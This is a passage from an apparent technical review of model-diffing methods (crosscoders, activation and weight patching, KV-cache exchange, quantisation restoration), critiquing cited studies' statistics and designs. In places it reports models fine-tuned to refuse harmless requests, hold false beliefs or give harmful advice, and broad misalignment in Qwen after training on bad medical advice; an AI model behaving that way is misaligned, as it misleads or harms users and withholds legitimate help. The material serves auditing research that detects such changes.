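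| Comparison | L1: failed / labelled | BatchTopK: failed / labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 / 3,176 | 1 / 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 / 2,442 | 13 / 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 / 1,844 | 2 / 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 235 / 246 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 58 / 59 | 0 / 0 |

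BatchTopK's false-positive rate of zero in the last two rows is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because it labelled nothing. Its relative decoder norm can also miss features that are specific to one model. In the Gemma base–chat comparison, 301 BatchTopK features had both ratios below 0.2, against 13 in the L1 crosscoder. At most 134 of those 301 can have been labelled chat-only, so the cut-off of 0.9 missed more than half.

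Many of the labelled features are easy to interpret. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, and another fires when a user states something false. When Minder and colleagues added the first feature to the chat model's activations on the question "How do I make cheese?", the model began by refusing to give instructions.

### Testing the labels on the model's output

Minder and colleagues also tested whether features with a high relative decoder norm account for the difference in behaviour. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added a chosen set of features in their chat-model form, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the resulting output's KL divergence from the chat model's normal output on 512 conversations.

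The 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms were taken from each crosscoder, and the top half was compared with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens scored in each response by 50 per cent, and the bottom half reduced it by 6 per cent. With L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When the L1 features were ranked by latent scaling instead, the highest-ranked half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found useful chat features, but the relative decoder norm didn't identify them.

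The test itself may explain part of the gap between 50 and 6 per cent. The published formula adds a feature's whole chat decoder vector without subtracting the base decoder vector. Only 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK features were chat-only, so most of the others were already present to some degree in the base activations. Adding their full chat vectors would overshoot, especially in the bottom half. Adding the difference between the two decoder vectors would avoid this.

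Even the full dictionary only partly explains what changed. Replacing all of its features reduced the divergence by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens but by 59 per cent over whole responses, with almost identical results for both crosscoders. Over whole responses, replacing the part of the activations that the crosscoders did not reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than replacing the features did.

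About 40 per cent of the BatchTopK chat-only features fired mainly on the chat template's markers. Swapping in the chat model's activations at those markers alone worked as well as adding the top half of the features, or slightly better. Some of these features may therefore reflect the chat model's familiarity with the format, so training another crosscoder on plain text would help. Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that now fires in new places.

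### Exclusive features by design

BatchTopK training still favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model takes priority over a feature that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model, because the shared feature lowers the total loss by 1.2. Anthropic's 2025 update on crosscoders in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports a related effect in toy models. Features compete for limited space in the dictionary, so an exclusive feature has to encode more information to be included, which can make it harder to interpret.

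Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution is the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which can compare models with different architectures. It reserves part of the dictionary for features exclusive to model A, part for features exclusive to model B and the rest for shared features. Each exclusive feature's decoder is fixed at zero in the other model. By contrast, in an ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had Qwen decoders about an eighth as long as their Llama decoders.

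This design fixes the relative decoder norm of every exclusive feature at 0 or 1, so the norm is no longer a finding. The number of exclusive features is not a finding either, because the researcher sets it in advance, at 5 per cent of the dictionary in the main experiments. Shared concepts can still end up in the reserved places. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but it usually produced more false positives. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also reports that many features in the reserved places correspond to shared concepts.

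Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check separately whether a feature is exclusive to one model. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate the feature. They then steer each model by adding its own version of the feature to its activations, and a language model rates how similar the effects are. Features from the reserved places more often had effects that did not transfer. This check is independent of the crosscoder, but a linear map that fits common directions best may translate a rare shared feature badly and make it look exclusive.

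The method did find an unexpected difference, a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. The researchers recommend the method for screening, because most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They also use "exclusive" to refer only to how a model represents a concept. For example, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is exclusive to Qwen because Llama has no direct linear equivalent, but Llama may still have the concept.

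### Delta-Crosscoder and small changes

In preliminary tests, the cross-architecture method had trouble with the more common comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and rare enough for an ordinary crosscoder to ignore. They reserve 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that may differ and add a loss on the difference between the two models' activations:

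$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^{c} - h^{o}) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\,(d_j^{\,c} - d_j^{\,o}) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the set of reserved features, so shared features can't account for the difference. The training text includes responses from both models to general prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

The new loss changes which features the crosscoder learns, but Kassem and colleagues still rank the reserved features by relative decoder norm, then test the top three by steering. In each of ten models with known changes, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give harmful advice, they found at least one feature with the expected effect. A BatchTopK design with designated shared features succeeded on six of the models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

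The paper describes this as a false-positive rate of zero, but the figure measures misses, since a method fails only if it finds no working feature. In most cases, only the first of the three candidates had a systematic effect. A researcher who relied on the relative decoder norm alone would therefore often have picked two features that don't explain the change.

The steering tests also show that a high relative decoder norm doesn't mean a capability is new. Adding the baking feature to the original model made it endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes. The original model could therefore already respond to the feature's direction, even though it didn't normally produce the behaviour.

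To test whether the crosscoder invents differences, Kassem and colleagues trained it on two identical copies of a model. The relative decoder norms of the reserved features all lay between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring about the training procedure. But identical copies have no differences for the new loss to fit, so measuring the noise floor would again require two copies fine-tuned with different random seeds.

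*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* avoids the relative decoder norm. It trains sparse adapters that run beside the original model's MLP layers, and labels every adapter feature as specific to fine-tuning. As with reserved places, this label comes from the design and doesn't show that the concept is new.

A continuous measure avoids forcing features into two groups. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses latent scaling to describe features as amplified, reduced or unchanged, but its published formula fits each model's activations with a multiple of that model's own decoder vector. If a feature's decoder vector has length 0.2 in one model and 1.0 in the other, and both fit well, the two multiples will be about equal and won't show the fivefold difference. Using the same vector for both models, as Minder and colleagues do, preserves the difference.

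### Percentages of a few features

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a version given further training with SimPO, which trains a model on preferences between responses. When they trained a crosscoder directly on the two models, they found no feature exclusive to either, and most relative decoder norms lay between 0.3 and 0.6.

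They then compared each model with their common base model, using a separate BatchTopK crosscoder for each pair and latent scaling to select the features. They found 113 features specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. A language model sorted these features into categories, and the study reports how much each category's share of the features changed. The main results include a 151.7 per cent rise for instruction following and a 68.5 per cent fall for hallucination detection.

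The published shares match whole-number counts out of 112 features for the first model and 89 for the second:

| Category | Share of features (%) | Reported change | Matching counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.79 → 4.49 | +151.7% | 2 → 4 |
| Hallucination detection | 3.57 → 1.12 | −68.5% | 4 → 1 |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25 → 8.99 | +43.8% | 7 → 8 |
| Safety and moderation | 16.07 → 21.35 | +32.8% | 18 → 19 |
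| Information processing | 16.96 → 17.98 | +6.0% | 19 → 16 |

Much of the reported growth comes from the total falling from 112 features to 89. A category with the same number of features in both models would appear to grow by 25.8 per cent (112/89 = 1.258). Safety gained only one feature, and information processing lost three even though its share rose. The fall in hallucination detection could also easily be due to chance. If five such features were divided at random between lists of 112 and 89, at least four would land in the longer list about a quarter of the time.

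These percentages describe the make-up of two lists. They don't measure how strong the features are, how often they fire or how much they affect the output, so they can't show that SimPO made the model 68.5 per cent worse at detecting hallucinations. Boughorbel and colleagues say in their limitations section that the analysis can't establish causal links to performance, although elsewhere they write that the changes explain performance.

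Human ratings on the LMArena leaderboard don't follow the percentages closely either. Instruction following gained 12 points, one of the smallest gains among the eleven categories. Coding gained 19 points, or 6 after adjusting for style, even though the share of features for code generation fell by 28.1 per cent.

The lists are still useful for choosing features to test. However, a researcher should retrain each crosscoder with another random seed and recount the categories before interpreting a difference of one to three features. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder with three seeds, some features that clearly affected behaviour appeared in only two of the runs.

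## Testing causes by exchanging activations and weights

Researchers can use importance scores and learned features to look for where fine-tuning may have changed a model. To test whether one of those changes produced the new behaviour, they have to move it from one model into the other and measure the effect.

### Why removing a component is not enough

Many studies instead switch off a component in the changed model. If accuracy falls, the changed model depends on that component, but it may have depended on it before training too. This seems to be true of the supposedly new reasoning heads that Park and colleagues removed.

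In the toy model from the first section, removing head A from the changed model reduces the logit difference *D* from 5 to 0, although fine-tuning did not alter that head. Exchanging A for the original model's A reveals that it was unaltered, because *D* stays at 5.

### Exchanging activations

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations between two models on the same prompt. A full test goes in both directions:

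1. Run both models on the prompt, store their activations and record their scores.
2. Run the original model again, but overwrite the chosen component's output with the one stored from the changed model. The original's own weights compute everything downstream.
3. Run the changed model again with the original's stored output in the same place.
4. Repeat over many prompts, and compare both effects with the gap between the two models.

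Let $f$ be the average score, $O$ the original model, $C$ the changed model and $S$ the set of exchanged components. The two results, as fractions of the gap, are

$$\text{added}(S) = \frac{f(O_{S\leftarrow C}) - f(O)}{f(C) - f(O)}, \qquad \text{removed}(S) = \frac{f(C) - f(C_{S\leftarrow O})}{f(C) - f(O)}$$

Adding resembles denoising, and removing resembles noising.

Prakash and colleagues used the method to explain why fine-tuning a model on arithmetic also made it better at tracking what is in a set of boxes. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66 per cent of them correctly, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82 per cent. In the original model, a circuit of 72 heads matched the whole model's 66 per cent when every other head's output was replaced by its average. The same heads reached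 73 and 72 per cent in the two arithmetic models. Random circuits of that size averaged about 1 per cent in those models.

Prakash and colleagues then copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic models' accuracy. This supports the conclusion that fine-tuning improved a mechanism Llama-7B already had. It doesn't show that training improved the fetching heads, because they come last in the chain and their outputs reflect any improvement earlier in it. The researchers also copied activations in only one direction, so they didn't test whether the arithmetic models would lose their advantage if those heads' outputs were replaced with Llama-7B's.

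### Exchanging weights

Weight patching separates a component's own change from the changes it inherits. The researcher copies some of one model's weights into the other, then runs the resulting model and recomputes every activation.

In the earlier example, fine-tuning only multiplies head A's output by 1.5, which raises *D* from 4 to 6. The table shows how each exchange affects *D*.

| Exchange | Head A | MLP layer M |
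|---|---|---|
| Changed activation into the original | 4 → 6 | 4 → 6 |
| Original activation into the changed model | 6 → 4 | 6 → 4 |
| Changed weights into the original | 4 → 6 | 4 → 4 |
| Original weights into the changed model | 6 → 4 | 6 → 6 |

Exchanging component M's activations recovers the full difference between the models, even though training did not change M's weights, because M's stored output already includes the stronger signal from component A. Exchanging A's activations also recovers the full difference, so the two recoveries add up to 200 per cent. Exchanging weights instead recovers the difference only for A, because training changed A's weights and not M's.

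For whole layers, exchanging activations and exchanging weights can give the same result. Replacing the original model's entire residual stream after layer 12 with the changed model's, at every token position, gives the same output as using the changed model's weights up to layer 12 and the original weights after it.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on instruction following. Many different answers can obey an instruction, so the paper scores activations instead of a single token. It averages the difference between the instruction-tuned model's activations with and without an instruction, such as one to answer in capital letters. A model's score is how closely its activations align with the direction of that average difference. A component's score is the fraction of the gap between the two models' scores that closes when the component's changed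 weights are copied into the original model.

For an MLP neuron, they copied all the incoming and outgoing weights. For an attention head, they copied only the query and output weights, because some models share key and value weights between heads. This test would miss a change in the keys or values, so heads may look less important than neurons.

On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, exchanging activations pointed mainly to heads in the middle layers, while exchanging weights pointed more to neurons in early layers. Switching off a few of the top heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads in the original model recovered little, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons carry the change and the heads gather and pass on the result, as M does in the table. They copied weights only from the changed model into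 the original, so their evidence that the changed model needs those neurons comes from switching them off, which has the same weakness as any removal test.

Testing every neuron in the 3B model with exact weight patching took about 25 hours on three graphics cards, while a gradient estimate took six seconds. The estimate found 80 per cent of the top 1,000 neurons that exact patching identified in the 3B model, but only 49 per cent in a 13B model, so it is better for choosing candidates than for final scores.

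### When two changes work together

Suppose the original model scores 0 on some task and the changed model scores 10. A researcher builds two mixed models by exchanging the weights of the early or late half of the layers:

| | Original late layers | New late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original early layers | 0 | 3 |
| New early layers | 2 | 10 |

Adding the new early layers to the original model raises the score by 2. Removing them from the changed model lowers it from 10 to 3. The early change therefore accounts for 20 per cent of the improvement by the first test and 70 per cent by the second. For the late layers, the figures are 30 and 80 per cent. Both tests are correct, but the first measures the early change with the original late layers and the second with the new ones.

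The interaction is the part of the improvement that appears only when both changes are present:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{early}) - f(\text{late}) + f(\text{neither}) = 10 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 5$$

Here it accounts for half the improvement. If a study must give one number per part, it can average the two directions, which gives 4.5 for the early layers and 5.5 for the late ones. These averages add up to 10, but they hide how little either set of layers does alone. Reporting all four scores takes little extra space.

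Sun and colleagues found signs of such interaction among the early neurons they studied. Switching off a fairly small group could make performance collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore understate the group's effect.

The interaction is negative if either change is enough alone. If changing either half of the layers alone had an effect of 9 and changing both had an effect of 10, adding the early change first would increase the effect by 9, but removing it from the pair would reduce the effect by only 1. Researchers who only removed changes would conclude that neither half mattered.

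*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses. The score was the log-probability of the response people preferred minus that of the one they rejected. Copying a layer's activations from the tuned model into the original raised the score, most strongly in the middle layers. Copying in the other direction had little effect.

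Putting the original model's activations into the tuned model's middle layers had only a weak effect on its preference for the better responses, which suggests that the tuned model's later layers can produce the preference without the changed signal. This counts against Chaudhury's conclusion that preference training works through a bottleneck in the middle layers. If the tuned model depended on such a bottleneck, the swap should have removed much of the preference. A regression also singled out layer 8, but its coefficient was negative (−0.18), so a larger change in activations there went with a smaller gain.

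### How a prompt carries a fine-tuned behaviour

When a language model writes an answer, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, per attention head for each earlier token, so that it doesn't have to process the token again. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that position, and the value is what they copy from it. These vectors form the KV cache. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) exchanged this cache between three original models and versions of each fine-tuned on 12 tasks. If a behaviour moves with the cache, its cause lies in how the fine-tuned model reads the prompt; otherwise, it lies mainly in how the model writes the answer.

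The two directions together distinguish four cases:

| | Changed model loses the behaviour with the original's cache | Changed model keeps the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Original gains the behaviour from the changed cache** | The cache carries it: always answering in German, refusing harmless requests | Cache and answer-writing weights each suffice: step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Original does not gain it** | Both are needed together: broad misalignment in Qwen, if the exchange leaves out the last prompt token | The answer-writing weights carry it: extracting data as JSON |

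Broad misalignment here means harmful answers outside the topic of the training data. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time. The original model never did, but it gave them 4.8 per cent of the time with the changed cache at every position, including the answer's. Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the chat template's markers and the last token of the prompt. Fine-tuning may store the behaviour there because these tokens are the same in every training example.

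Loos and Eberle also varied the learning rate, and their results show how much a one-way test can miss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA to answer in German, then exchanged the original and changed models' caches for all but the last token of the prompt. With the changed model's cache, the original model answered in German 78 to 97 per cent of the time at every learning rate. With the original model's cache, the changed model stopped answering in German completely at rates up to 0.00001, but still did so 64 per cent of the time at 0.0001 and 86 per cent at 0.0002. The changed model therefore depended on its own cache at low rates, while at high rates either the changed cache or the changed weights were usually enough to produce German. Full fine-tuning followed the same curve as LoRA at about eight times the learning rate.

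Loos and Eberle cite studies in which caches trained to carry a skill matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, so the failure to transfer JSON extraction doesn't show that a cache can't carry one. Their own result applies to the caches of models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

### What the recovered score contains

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) examines how few components can account for a fine-tuned model's improvement. It first proves that if training changed only certain components, copying all their outputs into the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, because everything else computes the same function of the same inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so copying the outputs of a small set of components can be expected to recover only part of the improvement.

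Asiaee fine-tuned Pythia-410M on three question sets, with three random seeds each. The score was the average log-probability of the reference answer and the end marker after it. Asiaee patched each of the 408 heads and MLP layers separately to rank them, then patched the top-ranked ones together.

| Question set | Recovered by 5 components | Recovered by 16 components | Part of the gain from the end marker |
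|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| Broad knowledge | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| Biomedical research | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |

The improvement was most concentrated where much of it came from learning when to stop. The five components carry a change in the form of the answer. They can't be where the model stored broad knowledge, because its accuracy on the broad-knowledge questions was 22.7 per cent before training and 23.9 per cent after, and guessing would give 25. On the biomedical questions, accuracy rose from 40 to 54 per cent, but the changed model answered "yes" to nearly all of them.

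Asiaee states that the score includes formatting and stopping. Anyone who repeats the design should score the answer and the end marker separately, and patch for each.

Finding these components also didn't help Asiaee choose which layers to train. Small LoRA adapters on the layers containing the top-ranked heads had an average loss of 1.310 on the mathematics problems, compared with 1.278 for adapters on randomly chosen layers and 1.227 for adapters of the same total size spread over every layer. Asiaee chose the layers by their heads alone, although MLP layers ranked highest overall, so choosing them differently might lower the loss.

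### Models that nobody trained

An exchange creates a mixed model whose components receive inputs that did not occur in their training. The score may then fall because the mixed model is broken, not because the researcher has removed the cause they were looking for. Loos and Eberle checked for such breakdowns. When they put the original model's cache into models trained to convert sentences into nested labels, for both the prompt and the generated tokens, 17 to 41 per cent of the answers degenerated into repetition. The answers stayed coherent in most other tests.

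A mixture can also score above 100 per cent. In a larger Pythia model, Asiaee's top 16 components recovered 107 per cent of the improvement. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report a similar excess when copying activations between two prompts in a single model. Copying them at two words of a film review moved the output about 120 per cent as far as replacing the whole review. A recovery of 103 per cent is no better than one of 97 per cent, because both mixtures differ from the changed model. The distance between each mixture's full output distribution and the changed model's would show by how much.

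Several checks take little effort. Copying a model's activations into itself should change nothing, so any effect reveals a programming error. Testing the mixed model on unrelated tasks shows whether it still works in general. Blending the two models' activations in small steps also helps, because a sudden jump halfway suggests the result depends on a state that neither model normally produces.

### Corruption, recovery and redundancy

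Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, deliberately damaged GPT-2 small's ability to complete the name prompt by fine-tuning it on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06.

They then copied attention patterns, which determine how much a head attends to each token, from the damaged model into the original. The heads with the largest effects were mostly those already known to carry out the task. For head 11 in layer 8, copying the pattern lowered the logit difference, but copying the head's whole output raised it. The output also depends on the head's value and output weights, which training had changed too, so the effect of the new pattern depends on the weights it is combined with.

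Retraining on correct sentences restored the behaviour, and the circuits found in the restored models reproduced 95 and 96 per cent of the full models' performance. Chhabra and colleagues take this as evidence that the original mechanism returned. The recovery shows that further training can undo the damage, but not that the known heads had caused it. Copying those heads' original weights into the damaged model would test that directly, without retraining.

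Redundancy complicates all such tests. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on correct sentences, the model became better at compensating for the loss of one important head because other heads had begun to do the same job. Exchanging one head in the fine-tuned model may then have almost no effect, even if training greatly strengthened that head.

Exchanging components in groups can reveal causes that single exchanges miss. If training gave two heads the same new function, restoring the original weights of only one leaves the behaviour in place, while restoring both removes it. There are too many possible groups to test them all, so it makes sense to start with large ones, such as a quarter of the layers, and divide those that have an effect. If restoring a large group's original weights has no effect, its trained weights still need to be tested in the original model, because the rest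 of the trained model may hold a second copy of the function.

### Directions that create their own effect

A researcher can exchange a component's activation along one direction instead of exchanging the whole component. Some methods learn that direction by training it to change the output. A direction learned this way can affect the output even where the difference between the two models does not.

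Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation by (1, 0), and the later layers respond only to the second coordinate. Exchanging the whole activation has no effect on the output. But the difference (1, 0) has a component of (0.5, 0.5) along the diagonal direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, so exchanging the activation only along that direction changes the second coordinate, and therefore the output, by 0.5. Fine-tuning didn't change the second coordinate, so the partial exchange created this effect.

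The numbers come from an example by Tanyel and Ayvaz, who studied patches between two prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for two models. They found the problem is common. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to produce the other prompt's answer moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole prompt did. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt, most of the excess disappeared.

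A study that uses a learned direction should also exchange the whole activation at the same place. If the direction has the larger effect, the excess doesn't measure anything that fine-tuning did. The whole exchange will often recover only part of the gap between the models, because their later weights differ too, but it is still the right reference for the direction's effect.

### Random directions as a baseline

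Even an untrained direction needs a baseline, because any replacement may disturb the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned on a single narrow topic, such as false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When they added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model generated text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

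To test whether the changed model uses this direction, they replaced its activation along the direction with the original's value. If $\delta$ is the average difference, and $h^{o}$ and $h^{c}$ are the original and changed activations at one token, the new activation is

$$\tilde h = h^{c} - \frac{\delta^{\top}(h^{c} - h^{o})}{\lVert\delta\rVert^{2}}\,\delta$$

In all three models they tested, this increased the loss on the fine-tuning data, so the direction did help to predict that data.

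As a baseline, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues used 64 directions, each the difference between the original model's activations on two tokens picked at random from chats. The model produced both activations, so their difference probably lies in a direction that it uses. Random vectors would have been too easy a baseline. Replacing a random direction does little, since activations have many dimensions and later layers may hardly respond to most of them. On the fine-tuning data, the real direction had a much larger effect than the baseline directions in every model.

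On ordinary text, the exchange slightly improved predictions in Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the direction is a form of overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B, the exchange made predictions slightly worse, but the random directions used as a baseline did about as much harm, so this result doesn't show that the direction is useful for ordinary text. The two Gemma models had diverged so much that mixing their activations along almost any direction was disruptive.

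Random sets of exchanged components should likewise match the chosen set in number, type and depth. In Asiaee's larger Pythia model, five components chosen by patching recovered 94 per cent of the improvement, and five random ones recovered 4 per cent. The five whose activations had changed most worsened the score by 71 per cent of the improvement.

Noise can be a misleading control. Chaudhury replaced activations with random noise and found almost no change in the preference score. But that score is a difference between two responses, and noise may make both about equally improbable, which would keep the difference near zero even if the noise has badly damaged the model's output. Activations from the changed model on a different prompt would be a stricter control.

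### Control fine-tunes and repeated seeds

If the changed model comes directly from the original, copying weights between them can show that a weight change caused a difference in behaviour. As with importance scores, linking the weight change to the content of the training data also requires control fine-tunes.

Chhabra and colleagues report results that can serve as controls, although they present them as evidence that fine-tuning strengthens the name mechanism in general. GPT-2's logit difference on the name task rose from 3.55 to 6.32 after one pass through correct name sentences. It was 5.39 in a version fine-tuned on instructions, 4.5 in one fine-tuned on mathematics papers and 3.46 in one fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The gain from instruction data was about two-thirds of the gain from name sentences. The models' training settings differed, so the controls are rough, but they show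 that training on other data can also strengthen the name circuit.

A designed control works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the original on the target data several times, with different random seeds.
2. Fine-tune it equally often on unrelated data, with the same method, learning rate and number of steps. Check that the relative update sizes are similar.
3. Exchange the same component's weights between the original and each fine-tuned model, in both directions.
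4. Subtract the average effect in the control runs from the average effect in the target runs.

Suppose copying in layer 12 from a model with medical training raises a score for medical answers by 4 points, and copying it in from a control model with legal training raises the score by 3. Subtracting the second effect from the first leaves 1 point that is specific to medicine. The subtraction has to use raw scores because control models may not have improved on medical questions at all, and normalising their scores would then mean dividing by zero.

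The control data should be as narrow as the target data. If a model trained only on medical advice is compared with a control trained on broad data, the difference may come from the narrowness of the training data rather than its medical content. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues found that adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces of narrow training, and that broad chat training left few or none. Results from narrow fine-tunes may therefore also not carry over to chat models.

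Repeated seeds matter because each fine-tuning run is a single observation of what that training does. Using more prompts measures one pair of models more precisely, but doesn't show what another run would have produced. With three target runs and three controls, there are 20 ways to assign the six results to the two groups, so even a result where every target run shows a larger effect than every control would occur by chance one time in 20. With four of each, it would occur one time in 70. Repeating the training takes a lot of compute for large models, but a researcher can do it with small adapters or a smaller model of the same family.

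### The claim each design supports

The table shows the strongest conclusion each design can support, assuming its effects exceed the relevant noise and random baselines and the mixed models still work.

| Design | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Remove a component from the changed model | The changed model needs it on these prompts |
| Remove it from both models | The model came to depend on it more or less, for reasons that may lie elsewhere |
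| Copy its changed activation into the original | The changed signal at this point is enough to produce a given part of the behaviour |
| Copy its original activation into the changed model | The changed model relies on the changed signal at this point |
| Copy its changed weights into the original | The change in its own weights is enough to produce a given part of the behaviour |
| Copy its original weights into the changed model | The changed model needs that weight change for a given part of the behaviour |
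| Exchange weights both ways, singly and in groups | A given part of the behaviour comes from this component alone, and a given part from its interaction with others |
| Exchange activations along a learned direction | A patch in this direction can produce the behaviour, and the model's own change accounts for no more than the whole-activation exchange shows |
| Exchange weights both ways, with matched control fine-tunes and repeated seeds | Training on this kind of data, with this method, tends to change the behaviour through this component |

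## Comparing a quantised or pruned model with its original

Compressing a finished model changes its weights in a simpler way than fine-tuning, whose effects depend on the data, the random seed and thousands of training steps. Quantisation and pruning usually involve no gradient training, and a researcher knows the exact error in every weight. The researcher can also restore the original weights one layer at a time and measure how much of the lost performance returns.

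The simplest form of quantisation is round-to-nearest. A common version gives each row of a weight matrix its own step size $s$ and rounds every weight $w$ in the row to a multiple of it:

$$\hat w = s\cdot\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a row is 0.7, the step is 0.1 with 4 bits and about 0.0055 with 8. A weight of 0.26 then becomes 0.3 with 4 bits and 0.259 with 8.

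Round-to-nearest involves no randomness, so there are no training seeds to vary. But the results of methods that adapt the rounding to sample text vary with the sample. In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) found that the scores of models compressed with one such method, GPTQ, varied by 4 to 24 per cent.

The error in a layer's weights isn't enough to predict the error in its output, which also includes errors carried forward from earlier layers. Restoring the layer's own weights doesn't remove those earlier errors. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026), which adds small corrections to the layer outputs of 3-bit models, makes the same point. It also reports that perplexity improved but accuracy did not, so a repair test should measure the specific behaviour being studied.

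### Restoring or compressing one layer

The restoration test puts one layer's original weights into the compressed model, and the reverse test puts that layer's compressed weights into the original model. Researchers can express each effect as a fraction of the gap between the two models' scores.

When changes in different layers interact, the two tests can disagree completely. The table shows two extreme cases for a model with two layers.

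| | Compressing either layer alone | Restoring either layer alone |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs both layers intact | 100% lost | 0% recovered |
| The task needs only one layer intact | 0% lost | 100% recovered |

Testing every combination would avoid this problem, but a 32-layer model has more than four billion of them. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) therefore recommends compressing one layer at a time. In most of the networks that lost a lot of accuracy, a few sensitive layers caused most of the loss, but no layer stood out in BERT.

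Hu and Ramachandran used the restoration test on nine language models. They rounded every layer to 4 bits, raised one layer at a time to 8 bits and measured average performance on 22 tasks. Models with 8 bits throughout scored almost the same as the originals, so the test can use 8 bits in place of full precision. The table shows the share of the lost performance recovered in five of the models, with layers numbered from 0.

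| Model | Best single layer | Recovered by that layer | Recovered by the first and last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 43.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 36.5% | 5.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31 (the last) | 50.9% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 39.7% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 3.9% | −4.1% |

The best single-layer figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers mostly used the same samples to choose the layers and measure their recovery. Most of the damage was spread across many layers. On average, recovering 75 per cent of the loss required restoring about half of them.

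Activation patching did not predict which layers to restore. It pointed to the first and last MLP layers, but restoring the first and last layers recovered at most 13 per cent of the loss in six of the nine models. The size of the weight error did not predict which layers to restore either. In Qwen3-8B, restoring three layers removed only about 7 per cent of the total weight error but recovered all the lost performance.

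Across tasks, larger changes in attention-head activity were barely correlated with larger losses of accuracy (r = 0.05) after Hu and Ramachandran controlled for the model and the type of task. Without those controls, the correlation was 0.38. A large internal difference between an original and a quantised model is therefore weak evidence about where the loss of accuracy comes from.

The same three layers of Qwen3-8B show why single-layer results can mislead. Restoring the best layer recovered 39.7 per cent, and restoring the second-best as well raised this to 88.2 per cent. The second layer therefore added 48.5 percentage points, more than the best layer recovered alone.

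Restoring some layers of a quantised model to full precision can make it worse. *VLAQuantBench* (2026) tested a robot-control model that succeeded on 99 per cent of a set of tasks at full precision and 70.5 per cent with 167 layers quantised. Restoring 41 of those layers, which left 126 quantised, reduced its success rate to 7 per cent, perhaps because the errors in the 41 layers had partly cancelled errors elsewhere.

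### The evidence for damage in the last layers

*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how quantisation affects a model's recall of facts, such as which continent a landmark is on. Quantising to 4 bits lowered accuracy from 63 to about 60 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 78 to about 72 per cent in Llama3-8B. The paper concludes that quantisation "primarily affects the network's last layers".

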